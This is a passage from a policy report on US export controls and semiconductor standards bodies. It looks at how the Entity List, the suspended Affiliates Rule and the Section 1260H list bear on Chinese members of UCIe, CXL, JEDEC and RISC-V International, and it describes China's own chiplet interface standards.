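For established international bodies, the judgement still seems right. Huawei kept attending meetings after 2019 while some American companies held back, so the restriction reduced American influence and probably denied Huawei little. American companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best ideas from competitors, with or without export controls. The objection is stronger for a new consortium in which American companies hold much of the relevant know-how and would have taken part anyway. In that case, the exemption adds less American participation and could give a listed firm more information it does not already have. Die-to-die interfaces may be closer to this case. However, BIS considered competing national standards harmful in themselves, and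 excluding Chinese firms could encourage them.

### The Affiliates Rule

The recipient's identity still matters for anything that is not exempt, and BIS has tried to extend the restrictions to more recipients. According to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025), BIS used to apply a listed firm's restrictions only to parts of the firm that were not "legally distinct" from it, such as branch offices. A separately incorporated subsidiary could buy things that its parent could not, unless BIS listed the subsidiary too.

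On 30 September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list. The rule, known as the Affiliates Rule or the 50 percent rule, treats affiliates of certain other restricted parties, including those on BIS's Military End User List, in the same way.

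The rule combines listed firms' stakes in a company. If one listed firm owns 30 percent of a chip designer and another owns 25 percent, listed firms own 55 percent of the designer and the rule covers it. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed firm owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent of the designer, the rule covers the holding company and therefore the designer, even though the listed firm's economic share of the designer is only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5).

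If exporters know that a party to the transaction has a listed owner but cannot determine how much of the party that owner holds, they need a licence, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, in response to trade negotiations with China. The first suspension was to end on 9 November 2026. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued by BIS, extended it to 10 January 2027. In September, the two governments had extended their trade truce to the same date, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS has left the public comments on the rule for later rulemaking. It has not repealed the rule, which will take effect again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

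None of this affects exempt releases, because a recipient's owners matter only for items subject to the EAR. The American engineer can explain the register layout to the listed firm, its subsidiary, or a company whose owners nobody can identify.

During the suspension, the American company may be able to send the test die, if it is classified EAR99, to the listed firm's unlisted subsidiary without a licence, as long as it has no reason to expect the die to reach the parent. Once the rule applies, the company would need the same licence to send the die to the subsidiary as to the parent. The private conversation about a joint product would also become riskier if the other engineer worked for the subsidiary.

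The rule would also affect companies outside the United States. The EAR covers some foreign-made products that derive from US technology or equipment when certain listed firms, including Huawei, are involved in the transaction. Miller & Chevalier reports that in June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software for Huawei or its affiliates without US licences. The suspended text would extend these controls to companies at least half owned by such listed firms. A test die sent from a factory in Taiwan to a Huawei subsidiary could then need a US licence, even if no American company had handled it.

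The Affiliates Rule would make losing the exemption worse for a consortium whose standard might not count as published. Without the exemption, members could need licences to explain EAR99 circuits to listed firms and their affiliates, and they would have to find out who owned each participant's employer. Publishing the specification openly would spare them that work for what they say in meetings, but not for the dies they bring to a plugfest.

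## Chinese members in the UCIe consortium

The UCIe consortium accepts Chinese companies as members, and one of them, Alibaba, joined its board in 2022. Chinese companies made up about a fifth of its 2024 member list. Each company's class of membership determines how much unpublished work it sees.

### Who may join and what they pay

UCIe is a Delaware non-profit corporation with three classes of member. Promoters sit on the board and lead the organisation, contributors join the working groups that write the specification, and adopters wait for the finished text. The UCIe Consortium's *Participation Agreement* (2022) sets the fees, and *Introducing the UCIe 2.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2024) lists what contributors and adopters get for them.

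| | Promoter | Contributor | Adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year fee (June 2022) | $50,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Board | Has a seat | May seek election | No |
| Working groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drafts between versions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patent protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These fees include a one-time joining charge. Trader put a contributor's regular dues at $10,000 a year, so a contributor's joining charge was apparently another $10,000. A company cannot apply to be a promoter. On its *Become A Member* page, the UCIe Consortium invites applications only for the other two classes. Contributors reach the board by election.

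For export control, the step from adopter to contributor matters more than the step from contributor to promoter. Adopters learn what the consortium decided, while contributors also read the intermediate drafts and hear why the group rejected the alternatives. By 2024, UCIe had technical groups for electrical design, protocols, form factor and compliance, manageability and security, systems and software, and cars. A chip company of any size can afford the $20,000 to sit in on these groups.

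The participation agreement does not mention nationality or export-control lists. It takes effect once the applicant has signed it and UCIe has countersigned it and received the fee. UCIe can therefore turn an applicant down, although the agreement states no grounds for doing so. Membership renews automatically each year until the member withdraws or UCIe ends it.

Members also agree in advance to obey the consortium's policies, including any later amendments. UCIe could presumably adopt a policy keeping restricted companies out of certain meetings and apply it to existing members without asking them to sign anything new.

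### Patents and the public copy

A company that builds a die to the UCIe specification may need other companies' patented inventions. Engineers call a patent "essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using it. By signing the participation agreement, a member accepts UCIe's intellectual property policy, which governs how members treat each other's patents. According to Mondaq's *The Chiplet Shift*, companies must license patents essential to UCIe on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

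A Chinese member that builds UCIe dies may still have to pay American patent holders, since "reasonable" terms can include royalties, and it owes them licences on the same terms for its own essential patents. When a system combines dies from several suppliers, according to Mondaq, no single company controls the whole system and it is less certain who has to clear the patents. If an Alibaba processor shared a package with another company's networking die, the two companies would have to settle this in their contract.

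Outsiders can read the specification without joining, but they get much less than members do. Under the terms in the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Specification 1.0* (2022), anyone may request an evaluation copy on behalf of an organisation. The organisation may use the copy only internally, for non-commercial evaluation. It may not alter the document or make anything derived from it, and UCIe can end the arrangement at any time by written notice. If the reader sends comments, the consortium may use them permanently without paying.

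The evaluation terms give no permission to build anything. A non-member that implements UCIe does so at its own risk and has to obtain the patent rights it needs from their owners. If a start-up in Shenzhen sold a die that followed the evaluation copy, a UCIe member with an essential patent could sue it. The start-up could not invoke the protection that UCIe's policies give to members, which it could have had by joining as an adopter for $5,000.

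These terms restrict what readers do with the document, but they can do little to limit what their engineers learn from it. The evaluation copy may be enough for a company in China that does not expect to be sued, or that plans to sell only within China.

The terms are also relevant to whether UCIe's standard counts as "published", which the EAR's exemption for standards work requires. A licence to use the specification only "inside the End User entity" appears to restrict passing it on.

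UCIe probably qualifies, for two reasons. The evaluation terms do not expressly require secrecy. The adopter class also seems to meet BIS's condition for members-only standards, that anyone interested can join. Many Chinese companies have joined, which suggests that the consortium does not screen applicants by country. Its lawyers could remove any doubt by letting readers share the document. The consortium may already have done so for later versions, since the July 2022 terms apply only to version 1.0.

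### Alibaba's seat on the board

Alibaba and Nvidia won election to the board in August 2022, joining the ten founders. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express Consortium Announces Incorporation New Board Members* presented the two as part of a wider opening to new members. Alibaba, best known abroad for online shopping, also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and designs its own server processors and AI accelerators through its subsidiary T-Head. It could therefore use UCIe as both a buyer and a designer of chips.

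Das Sharma, an Intel engineer who later became chair of UCIe, told Trader at the time that the consortium had fixed the board's membership for four years to keep it stable. That period would have ended in the summer of 2026. Das Sharma's later presentation describes yearly elections for half the board's seats. Alibaba may therefore have had to stand for re-election within months of the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company.

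It probably still has the seat, though the recent evidence is weak. In August 2025, the UCIe Consortium named Alibaba among the 12 companies leading it. The UCIe Consortium's *Promoter Members* page still showed the same 12 in late October 2026:

- the chip designers AMD, Arm, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm
- the cloud and internet companies Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft
- the manufacturers Samsung and TSMC, and the packaging company ASE

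But the page also describes UCIe's 2022 incorporation as a future event. Its text seems to be four years old, so it is poor evidence about an election in 2026. The consortium's announcement of UCIe 4.0 on 12 November 2026, published by TechPowerUp as *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, identifies the board's leader as Cheolmin Park of Samsung, the consortium's president, but does not show whether Alibaba remains on the board.

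Alibaba's board seat gives it little technical information that a contributor could not get by sending engineers to the working groups. The seat is more valuable for the influence it gives Alibaba over the organisation. The board can change the fees, for example, and would presumably have a say in any policy on restricted companies. As one of 12 members, Alibaba could not decide such a policy alone under ordinary majority voting, but the other 11 would have to discuss it with Alibaba present or ask it to leave.

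### Counting the Chinese members

Das Sharma's presentation lists 144 members. Of these, 28 (19 percent) are mainland Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. This count excludes Taiwanese companies.

Ten of the 28 Chinese members have a Chinese city or province in their names, such as Innosilicon Microelectronics (Wuhan). The other 18 are counted as Chinese because of where they have their main offices or who owns them, which is occasionally debatable. The total includes ECARX, a supplier of car electronics with close ties to the carmaker Geely, although ECARX also has a large presence in Europe. The total excludes M2 Semiconductor and Neuron IP, two small companies whose home country is hard to establish. Different choices would change the total by two or three.

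| Main business | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and internet | 2 | Alibaba, Douyin Vision (ByteDance) |
| Chip design | 6 | EVAS Intelligence, Huixi, Kiwimoore, Sanechips, Unisoc, Zhaoxin |
| Circuit designs for licensing | 6 | Akrostar, Innosilicon, KNiulink, M Square, Nuclei, VeriSilicon |
| Memory | 3 | ChangXin, UniIC, Zentel |
| Packaging | 2 | JCET, Tongfu |
| Chip design software | 4 | Physim, Semitronix, UniVista, Xpeedic |
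| Other or unclear | 5 | Atron, Beijing Henghuizhixun, ECARX, Futurewei, xFusion |

Some companies do more than one of these things. VeriSilicon, for instance, designs whole chips for customers as well as licensing circuits.

Companies that license circuits or sell design software deserve more attention than their size suggests. A supplier such as KNiulink or Akrostar designs an interface circuit once and sells it to many chip companies. Through those sales, what its engineers learn in a UCIe working group can reach customers that have never joined the consortium, including customers on the Entity List. Dealings between two Chinese companies are also harder for BIS to observe than exports from the United States.

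Huawei does not appear on the member list under its own name. Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads, three other Chinese designers of AI accelerators, are also missing, as is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. BIS has placed all five on the Entity List. The participation agreement would not have kept them out, so they may have decided that joining was not worth the trouble, or UCIe may have discouraged them. Most of the Chinese companies on the list are not the ones that US controls on AI chips have targeted most directly.

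The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Update* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, has a newer list with the same 144 names, though its heading gives the total as more than 140 instead of more than 130. The list still includes Untether AI, a Canadian chip start-up that shut down in June 2025. The consortium claimed more than 150 members that August, so the list was probably incomplete as well as out of date. A few more Chinese companies may have joined without appearing on it.

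Neither list gives each member's membership class. All 28 could be contributors, but some of the smaller ones may be adopters that want patent protection and never attend a meeting. The count is therefore a better measure of Chinese interest in building to UCIe than of Chinese influence over the specification.

### Five members with a complicated status

Futurewei is Huawei's research company in the United States. BIS's 2019 listing of Huawei did not include Futurewei because it covered only affiliates outside the United States. An American engineer who explains an EAR99 circuit to Futurewei is dealing with a US company. But if the engineer knows that the explanation will reach Huawei in Shenzhen, it becomes an export to a listed firm and needs a licence unless it qualifies as standards work.

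If UCIe had followed IEEE's 2019 policy on subsidiaries, it would have treated Futurewei like Huawei. The difference between the two companies now matters less in the working groups, because the July 2024 rule exempts qualifying releases made there to either one.

Futurewei's membership may even benefit the Americans. The participation agreement binds a member's affiliates as well as the member. If UCIe's bylaws define "affiliates" in the usual way, to include a parent company, then Futurewei's signature commits Huawei to the consortium's patent policy. Huawei owns many patents on communications technology, and its promise to license them would benefit UCIe's other members.

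Sanechips is the chip design subsidiary of ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 over sales to Iran and removed it a year later. In April 2018, the Commerce Department used a separate power, a denial order, to cut ZTE off from all US exports, then lifted the order that July. UCIe has recently taken a year or more to produce each version of its specification, so a company with ZTE's history could have restrictions imposed and lifted while the consortium was preparing a single version.

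ChangXin Memory Technologies is China's leading maker of DRAM, the memory used in computers and in HBM stacks. The two US lists have treated it differently. BIS left ChangXin out when it added 140 parties, many of them in China's chip industry, to the Entity List in December 2024, but the Pentagon added the company to the Section 1260H list a month later. ChangXin has a growing commercial reason to follow UCIe because version 4.0, according to TechPowerUp, introduced a standard link between processors and the logic dies that control memory.

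xFusion was Huawei's business in servers with Intel-type processors until Huawei sold it in 2021 to an investor backed by the government of Henan province. Its history might make an American company cautious, but a former owner's place on the Entity List does not restrict it. BIS would have to list xFusion by name or, if the suspended Affiliates Rule returns, find that listed firms own at least half of it now.

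Tongfu Microelectronics packages and tests chips. In 2016, it bought 85 percent of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, and AMD remained a minority owner and a customer. Tongfu was packaging advanced American processors years before UCIe existed, and it learned far more about packaging them from that business than it is likely to learn from a standards group.

These past decisions may not reflect a company's status in December 2026. The Pentagon issued a new Section 1260H list in June, and ChangXin, which was listed in January 2025, is still designated only if it is on the new list. BIS can amend the Entity List at any time. A UCIe member that wants to send one of these companies a test die has to search both lists for the company's exact legal name, and after 10 January 2027 it may also have to research the company's owners.

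### The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba

In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The main legal effect is on defence procurement. Section 805 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, as Congress passed it, bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying other suppliers' goods or services that include a listed company's. The act exempts components, which would normally include a die inside a larger product.

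UCIe's members include companies with defence business, such as Microsoft and ForwardEdge ASIC, a chip design subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Once the second prohibition applies, these companies may not resell Alibaba's cloud services to the Pentagon. Attending a meeting with Alibaba's engineers is not a sale. A company that builds a die to a specification those engineers helped write is not buying from Alibaba either, because UCIe owns the specification. The case would be less clear if the company paid Alibaba for a patent licence.

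The listing did not change the export rules for standards work. American engineers can tell Alibaba's engineers the same things in a UCIe working group as they could in May 2026.

The listing did not require UCIe to respond either, at least under its participation agreement, which does not tie membership to any government list. The consortium's website continued to list Alibaba Cloud as a promoter, but the page is poorly maintained, so this is weak evidence that the company remained one.

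Other members may still become more cautious than the law requires, as some American companies did after Huawei was added to the Entity List in 2019. Unlike the Entity List, the Section 1260H list does not make it unclear what engineers may say. But a company hoping for Pentagon contracts might dislike sharing a board with Alibaba, and it could try to get Alibaba voted off at an election without giving a legal reason.

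An Entity List entry would be far more disruptive for Alibaba than the Pentagon's listing. Alibaba's engineers could probably stay in the working groups, where the exemption would cover low-level technology shared to develop the standard. Its board seat would be harder to manage, because directors are more likely to discuss where packaging technology is heading or what their companies want in five years, and those discussions may not relate closely enough to a particular standard to qualify. UCIe could keep Alibaba out of them, as IEEE did with listed firms in 2019, but a director who had to leave whenever the board discussed technology could do little of the job.

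### What members still have to obtain

UCIe membership gives a company the specification, some protection from patent claims and, if it is a contributor, a place in the discussion. The specification sets requirements such as data rates, bump spacing and the steps by which two dies start up a link. To produce a working chip, an engineering team still has to design circuits that meet those requirements in a particular manufacturing process, which is difficult at the speeds UCIe now specifies.

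Many companies license a finished circuit design instead of creating one, and the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, both UCIe members, are leading suppliers. The exemption for standards work does not cover these licences because they are ordinary commercial transactions. A supplier would generally need BIS's permission to sell a design to a firm whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, and UCIe membership does not help the firm get that permission. But six of the Chinese members also license circuit designs, and a listed firm may be able to buy from one of them, so BIS's control over this step depends on how far the American suppliers are ahead of the Chinese ones.

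Manufacturing is a tighter constraint. TSMC and Samsung, which operate the most advanced contract chip factories, sit on UCIe's board, but that gives other members no claim on their production. Each customer negotiates its own contract, and US rules limit which advanced chips the factories may make for Chinese customers. A Chinese member that knows the specification thoroughly may still have to build its die in an older process in China. It has more choice in packaging, since JCET and Tongfu are both large companies with customers worldwide.

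Testing against the standard can also require a physical export. According to Das Sharma, a laboratory tests a new die by placing it in a package beside a "golden die", a reference part known to follow the specification, and checking whether the two communicate correctly over connections with known properties. The exemption does not cover test dies, including golden dies, so an American company needs a licence to ship one to a listed firm in China. The firm could instead send its own die to a laboratory in the United States, but the laboratory might need a licence to send it back.

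## CXL, JEDEC and RISC-V as comparison cases

Huawei does not appear on UCIe's member lists, so UCIe offers little evidence of how a chip consortium operates when a prominent listed firm is a member. Huawei has been in the consortium behind CXL, a link between processors and memory, since 2019. It also has a seat on the board of RISC-V International, which maintains an open instruction set for processors. JEDEC, which writes the standard for high-bandwidth memory, is a useful comparison because the memory is hard to make even though JEDEC's standards are easy to obtain.

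### Huawei in the CXL consortium

Processors store copies of recently used data nearby, and accelerators may do the same. Compute Express Link (CXL) keeps these copies consistent, so that when one device changes a value, the other does not keep using the old one. It also lets several servers share a pool of memory.

Intel announced the CXL Consortium on 11 March 2019 and contributed the original technology (Intel, 2019). Huawei was one of nine initial promoters, along with Alibaba, Cisco, Dell EMC, Facebook, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Microsoft (Knowlton, *Incorporation and Expanded Board of Directors Propel the CXL Consortium*). BIS added Huawei to the Entity List two months after the announcement.

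The CXL Consortium kept Huawei as a member. In September 2019, its *Compute Express Link Consortium (CXL) Officially Incorporates; Announces Expanded Board of Directors* (2019) named Huawei among the companies announcing the incorporation. At the time, only companies that joined could get the specification, according to TechPowerUp's *Compute Express Link Consortium (CXL) Officially Incorporates* (2019).

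A month earlier, BIS had advised that sharing unpublished technology with a listed firm in a consortium's closed meetings could require a licence. The consortium does not seem to have explained publicly how its American members dealt with this. They may have shared only what they intended to publish, withheld some technology or obtained licences.

The consortium kept working regardless, releasing CXL 2.0 in November 2020 and CXL 3.0 in August 2022, a month before BIS extended its exemption to consortia of any structure. Its membership grew from more than 90 companies in September 2019 to more than 285 in December 2024, according to *How CXL Transforms Server Memory Infrastructure* (Godbole, Findley and colleagues, 2025). Having a listed firm among the founders evidently did not deter many companies. But these figures can't show how freely American engineers spoke when Huawei's engineers were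 present.

SPEC, another American organisation, which writes benchmarks for comparing computers, made the opposite choice and excluded companies on the Entity List. SPEC (2025) invited them back in June 2025, nearly a year after BIS took standards work outside the EAR. Both organisations faced the same regulations, so they probably chose differently because of their legal advice and appetite for risk.

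It is harder to establish whether Huawei still has a seat on CXL's board. An April 2026 version of the CXL Consortium's *Meet the Directors* lists ten directors and their employers. It includes Alibaba but not Huawei, though the list is incomplete, since it also omits Samsung's director. A July 2026 index of the consortium's website lists 15 people under "Leadership", and other pages identify the employers of 14 of them. Those 14 include someone from every initial promoter except Huawei. The remaining person is Alex Umansky, whose consortium entry reads only "Bio Coming".

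Umansky likely represents Huawei, but this is unconfirmed. IBM and Microchip also joined the board in 2019 and, like Huawei, have no identified director, so Umansky could represent either of them instead.

The CXL Consortium's July 2026 index of members lists Huawei and about 40 other mainland Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. They include ChangXin, the DRAM maker, and two companies that, like Huawei, are on the Entity List: Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory, and Phytium, a processor designer. BIS listed Phytium in 2021 over supercomputers that the agency linked to China's military. The same index includes Triad National Security, which runs the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Some entries are out of date (Fungible, for example, has belonged to Microsoft since 2023), so a few of the Chinese companies may have left too.

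Non-members can now read the CXL specification. The CXL Consortium (2025) described version 4.0 as "released to the public", but the terms in its *CXL Specification* (2026) closely match UCIe's. Non-members may evaluate the document but get no licence to build anything. Since February 2026, they have also needed the board's consent to process it with AI. As with UCIe, the standard probably still counts as "published" under the EAR.

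### JEDEC and high-bandwidth memory

JEDEC is based in Virginia and writes standards for HBM and for DDR, the ordinary memory in computers and servers. It has more than 300 member companies, according to its *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry*, which advertises access to "pre-publication materials and proposals" as a benefit of joining. A memory maker that sees a proposal early can start designing for it before the standard is final.

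Which Chinese memory makers get that head start is unclear. An undated copy of JEDEC's *Member List* includes Beijing Pinecone Electronics, the phone maker Xiaomi's chip design business, but not ChangXin. The copy is probably many years old, because it refers to "Google Inc.", a name Google dropped in 2017. ChangXin was founded only in 2016, so the list doesn't show whether it or YMTC belongs to JEDEC today. Both are in CXL's index, which suggests that neither avoids American standards bodies on principle.

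Membership would not be decisive anyway, because outsiders can get JEDEC's finished standards from its website, sometimes for a fee. The standard for HBM3, a recent generation, specifies that each stack has 1,024 data wires carrying up to 6.4 gigabits per second each, or about 819 gigabytes per second in total. It also defines the commands the processor sends and how the memory must respond.

JEDEC's standard specifies what the finished stack must do, but a manufacturer still has to work out how to build it. That means making good DRAM dies, thinning them, running thousands of vertical connections through each one, bonding eight or more together without ruining any, and keeping the stack cool enough to work. Companies keep most of this know-how to themselves.

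ChangXin's progress in ordinary memory suggests how long this can take. JEDEC published the DDR5 standard in July 2020. ChangXin unveiled its high-end DDR5 products more than five years later, in November 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's CXMT Takes Aim at Global Leaders With High-End DDR5 Memory Chips* (2025). ChangXin may have sold some DDR5 before that, and part of the delay could reflect weak demand for a new kind of memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still held 93.4 percent of the DRAM market in mid-2025.

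The gap has since narrowed. In May 2026, Liu reported in *Chinese memory module makers ramp up production* that the Chinese company Powev had begun mass-producing server memory with domestic DDR5 chips. But ChangXin was still widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM. All of China's would-be DRAM makers could read the same standard, so lack of access to it can't have held the others back.

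US controls apply directly to manufacturing. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, BIS restricted more of the equipment for producing HBM, DRAM and advanced packaging in December 2024. Some of these restrictions cover all of China, so they affect ChangXin even though BIS did not add the company to the Entity List at the time. BIS also greatly expanded its jurisdiction over chips and equipment made abroad. Two of the three leading memory makers are South Korean, so a control limited to American factories would have missed most of the supply.

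BIS also controls the finished memory if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack occupies roughly 110 square millimetres and has a bandwidth density of about 7.4, so it is controlled. The control applies even though the stack follows a public standard, and even if the buyer helped write that standard.

The control also affects what engineers can say at JEDEC, because the exemption for standards work does not cover technology this sensitive. With a listed firm present, an American engineer could propose a new command for the memory, but would probably need a licence to show how their company bonds the dies in an unreleased stack.

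### RISC-V's move to Switzerland

An instruction set architecture defines the instructions that software can use to control a processor. It might specify, for instance, that a certain pattern of 32 bits makes the processor add two numbers, and where the result goes. It leaves the design of the circuit open, so two companies can build very different processors that run the same software. Intel and AMD use the x86 instruction set, and most phones use one from the British company Arm, which charges for licences.

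RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Moore's *RISC-V* (2026), its approved specifications are royalty-free and anyone can build on them. A Chinese chip designer can use RISC-V instead of signing an agreement that Washington or London might later force an American or British company to end.

The RISC-V Foundation moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 and became RISC-V International. It did so to avoid certain US trade regulations, according to *China bets on open-source RISC-V for chip design* (Che, 2022). This must have been mainly a precaution, because the EAR did not apply to the published instruction set, but Huawei's listing had shown how quickly the rules for other technology could change.

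RISC-V's move out of the United States had limited legal effect, because the EAR still applies to what American participants share. A Qualcomm engineer in San Diego who sends an unpublished circuit to a RISC-V working group is exporting it, just as if the group were still in Delaware. But the organisation is no longer an American company, so the US government has less power over whom it admits and what it does with contributions from other countries.

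Chinese companies are well represented in RISC-V International. In 2022, half of its 20 "premier" members were Chinese, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, Che reported. In November 2026, the organisation listed 22 directors on its board, which is chaired by a Qualcomm executive. Six of the directors come from Chinese organisations, including Huawei and Phytium. That count includes RIOS Laboratory, whose co-director also teaches at an institute in Shenzhen.

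Chinese companies also have votes on technical questions at RISC-V International. The minutes of its technical steering committee, *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026), list Phytium and Alibaba Cloud as voting members, along with Microsoft and Synopsys. Alibaba's representative attended that day and Phytium's did not. These minutes are public, whereas it is hard to find out who is on CXL's board.

### The calls to restrict RISC-V

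In October 2023, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V, as Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023) reported. Senator Marco Rubio argued that China was developing open-source chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions and grow its chip industry", according to Evertiq. Eighteen lawmakers followed with a letter that November.

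Callista Redmond, then chief executive of RISC-V International, replied that RISC-V had drawn on contributions from around the world and that no single company or country controlled it. Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V* quotes her reply and compares RISC-V with Ethernet and USB, which are also open standards that everyone uses. In April 2024, the Commerce Department told the lawmakers it was reviewing the risks.

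Redmond's reply is accurate but does not really answer the objection. The lawmakers mainly worried that nobody could withhold an instruction set that nobody controls. Warner (2025), a letter from Senator Mark Warner to the head of BIS, makes this point more carefully than the 2023 statements. If Chinese companies depended on x86 or Arm, BIS could stop the owners from licensing to them. RISC-V removes that option, and American companies helped build it, partly to avoid paying licence fees.

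In his letter, Warner asked BIS to consider using its deemed-export powers when American companies contribute to projects that listed firms help govern. He also asked for guidance that companies could use when deciding which standards groups to join. He did not propose a ban, and he acknowledged that RISC-V holds "great promise" for American chip designers and that Chinese participation in open projects may be unavoidable. His concern extended beyond RISC-V to the foundation that oversees PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, and to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes networking standards for supercomputers.

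Warner wrote in the letter that Chinese firms made up "nearly half" of RISC-V International's directors, but they hold six of the 22 seats, or 27 percent. The board may have changed in between, since directors serve two-year terms and RISC-V International's *2026 Board of Directors Elections* (2026) scheduled a new vote for that summer. Warner may also have counted differently. The more serious claim, that two listed firms have seats, was still true in November 2026.

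The 2023 proposal would be difficult to carry out under the current rules. A deemed-export rule would do little unless BIS first narrowed the exclusions for published technology and standards work. BIS could instead try to restrict what Americans do, regardless of the information they use, as it already does for some work on missiles. But it would have to explain why helping to define an "add" instruction should be restricted in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the regulation of RISC-V "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive".

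The review appears to have produced no public result. In his letter, written about 17 months after the Commerce Department's reply, Warner asks for action and mentions no restriction already in force. When BIS tightened its AI chip controls in November 2026, it targeted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. The chair of the House China committee welcomed the closing of that loophole (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). As of early December 2026, Americans seem as free to work on RISC-V with Chinese companies as they were in 2023, and somewhat freer where those companies are listed, because of the July 2024 rule.

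### What a restriction could reach

| | CXL | JEDEC | RISC-V International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | United States (Delaware non-profit) | United States (Virginia) | Switzerland, since 2020 |
| Membership | Open to companies that accept its terms | Open to companies, more than 300 members | Open, with several tiers |
| Listed firms | Huawei, YMTC and Phytium are members | Current membership unclear | Huawei and Phytium have board seats |
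| Finished text | Free to evaluate, with no licence to build | Available, sometimes for a fee | Free to read and to build on |
| What a restriction on sharing could reach | Drafts, proposals and discussion | Early proposals and discussion | Whatever American participants have not published |
| What remains controllable anyway | Advanced chips and circuit designs | HBM stacks and the equipment to make them | Advanced chips, design software and manufacturing |

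If BIS withdrew the standards exemption and again required a licence to share any unpublished technology with listed firms, CXL would probably be affected most. Much of its drafting is closed to outsiders, and as an American organisation it might need a licence to send Huawei a draft even if no American engineer shared anything. Huawei would lose early access to the next version, but it could still read the version already released and would get the new one as soon as the consortium posted it on its website.

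JEDEC's members would face much the same problem in meetings, but the stakes for AI hardware would be lower than they look. The controls on HBM stacks and the tools for making them do not depend on who attends JEDEC, and would keep working even if ChangXin had a seat on every committee. If ChangXin were removed from all of them, it would lose perhaps a year or two of advance notice, which matters commercially but would not affect the quality of its equipment.

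Export controls on RISC-V standards work would mainly affect American companies. Chinese companies already have the approved instruction set and could keep developing it with the Swiss organisation's European, Taiwanese and other members. Qualcomm, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which all have directors on the board, would have to apply for licences or scale back their participation, as some American companies did in other standards bodies after 2019.

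The lawmakers could answer that American engineers do much of the best work on RISC-V, which would improve more slowly without them. This is plausible, especially for high-performance server processors. But the delay would also hurt American companies that have built products around RISC-V, and the Americans' withdrawal would give Chinese members a larger share of the votes on its future development. A Chinese company still needs design software and a factory to turn the instruction set into a chip. Experts told Che that RISC-V does not protect Chinese designers from US sanctions, because American companies dominate design software.

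The RISC-V foundation left the United States before anyone had restricted it, which is also a warning that the threat of restrictions alone can drive a standards body abroad. A consortium such as CXL or UCIe would find it harder to move, because American companies hold so many of its board seats and would remain subject to the EAR wherever it was incorporated. Its Chinese members could instead write their own standard.

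## China's own chiplet interface standards

Chinese companies and researchers launched the China Chiplet League in September 2020, partly to write their own die-to-die standard, according to *China's Fully Independent and Controllable Chiplet High-Speed Serial Port Standard*, an article on a chip distributor's website. Intel and its partners announced UCIe 18 months later. China now has three general die-to-die standards: a group standard that an industry association approved in December 2022, ACC 1.0 from early 2023, and the national standard GB/T 46280, which took effect on 1 March 2026.

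Three months after the UCIe announcement, Wang, Sha and Wang (2022) argued in *Chiplet 背景下的接口技术与标准化* for a Chinese standard for links between processor dies. They reasoned that no international standard had yet won and that Chinese companies could not be sure of being allowed to buy foreign chiplets. Without those chiplets, a shared interface would be much less useful to them. For links between processors and memory, they advised China to adopt the international HBM standard, because the big memory makers already built to it.

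The lead author had a commercial interest in the answer because he founded a company that designs chip interfaces, but the proposal was fairly moderate. The Chinese standard would be modeled on UCIe's layered structure and carry the same widely used protocols. Wang and colleagues also thought rival standards might coexist for years, as HDMI and DisplayPort have. Television makers backed HDMI and computer companies backed DisplayPort, and each market was large enough to sustain its own connector.

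### The 2022 group standard

Chinese law lets industry associations issue voluntary "group standards". The China Computer Interconnect Technology Alliance (CCITA) led work on the first such standard for chiplet interfaces. The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) approved it in December 2022 as T/CESA 1248-2023.

CESA was already planning a revision in May 2025. Its project list, *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2025 年第二批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025), allows six months for the work and names five main drafters: the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and three organisations in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai with a large chip industry. The original standard may have had different drafters.

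Hao Qinfen, a researcher at the Institute of Computing Technology and a leading figure in CCITA, has since taken similar work to the IEEE. In March 2024, the IEEE approved a project on a data bus for chiplets, with Hao as chair of the working group. According to IEEE SA, its standards arm, the project will specify an adapter layer that bridges the differences between the physical layers of existing standards. It will also specify a physical layer that can run at the speeds and widths those standards use.

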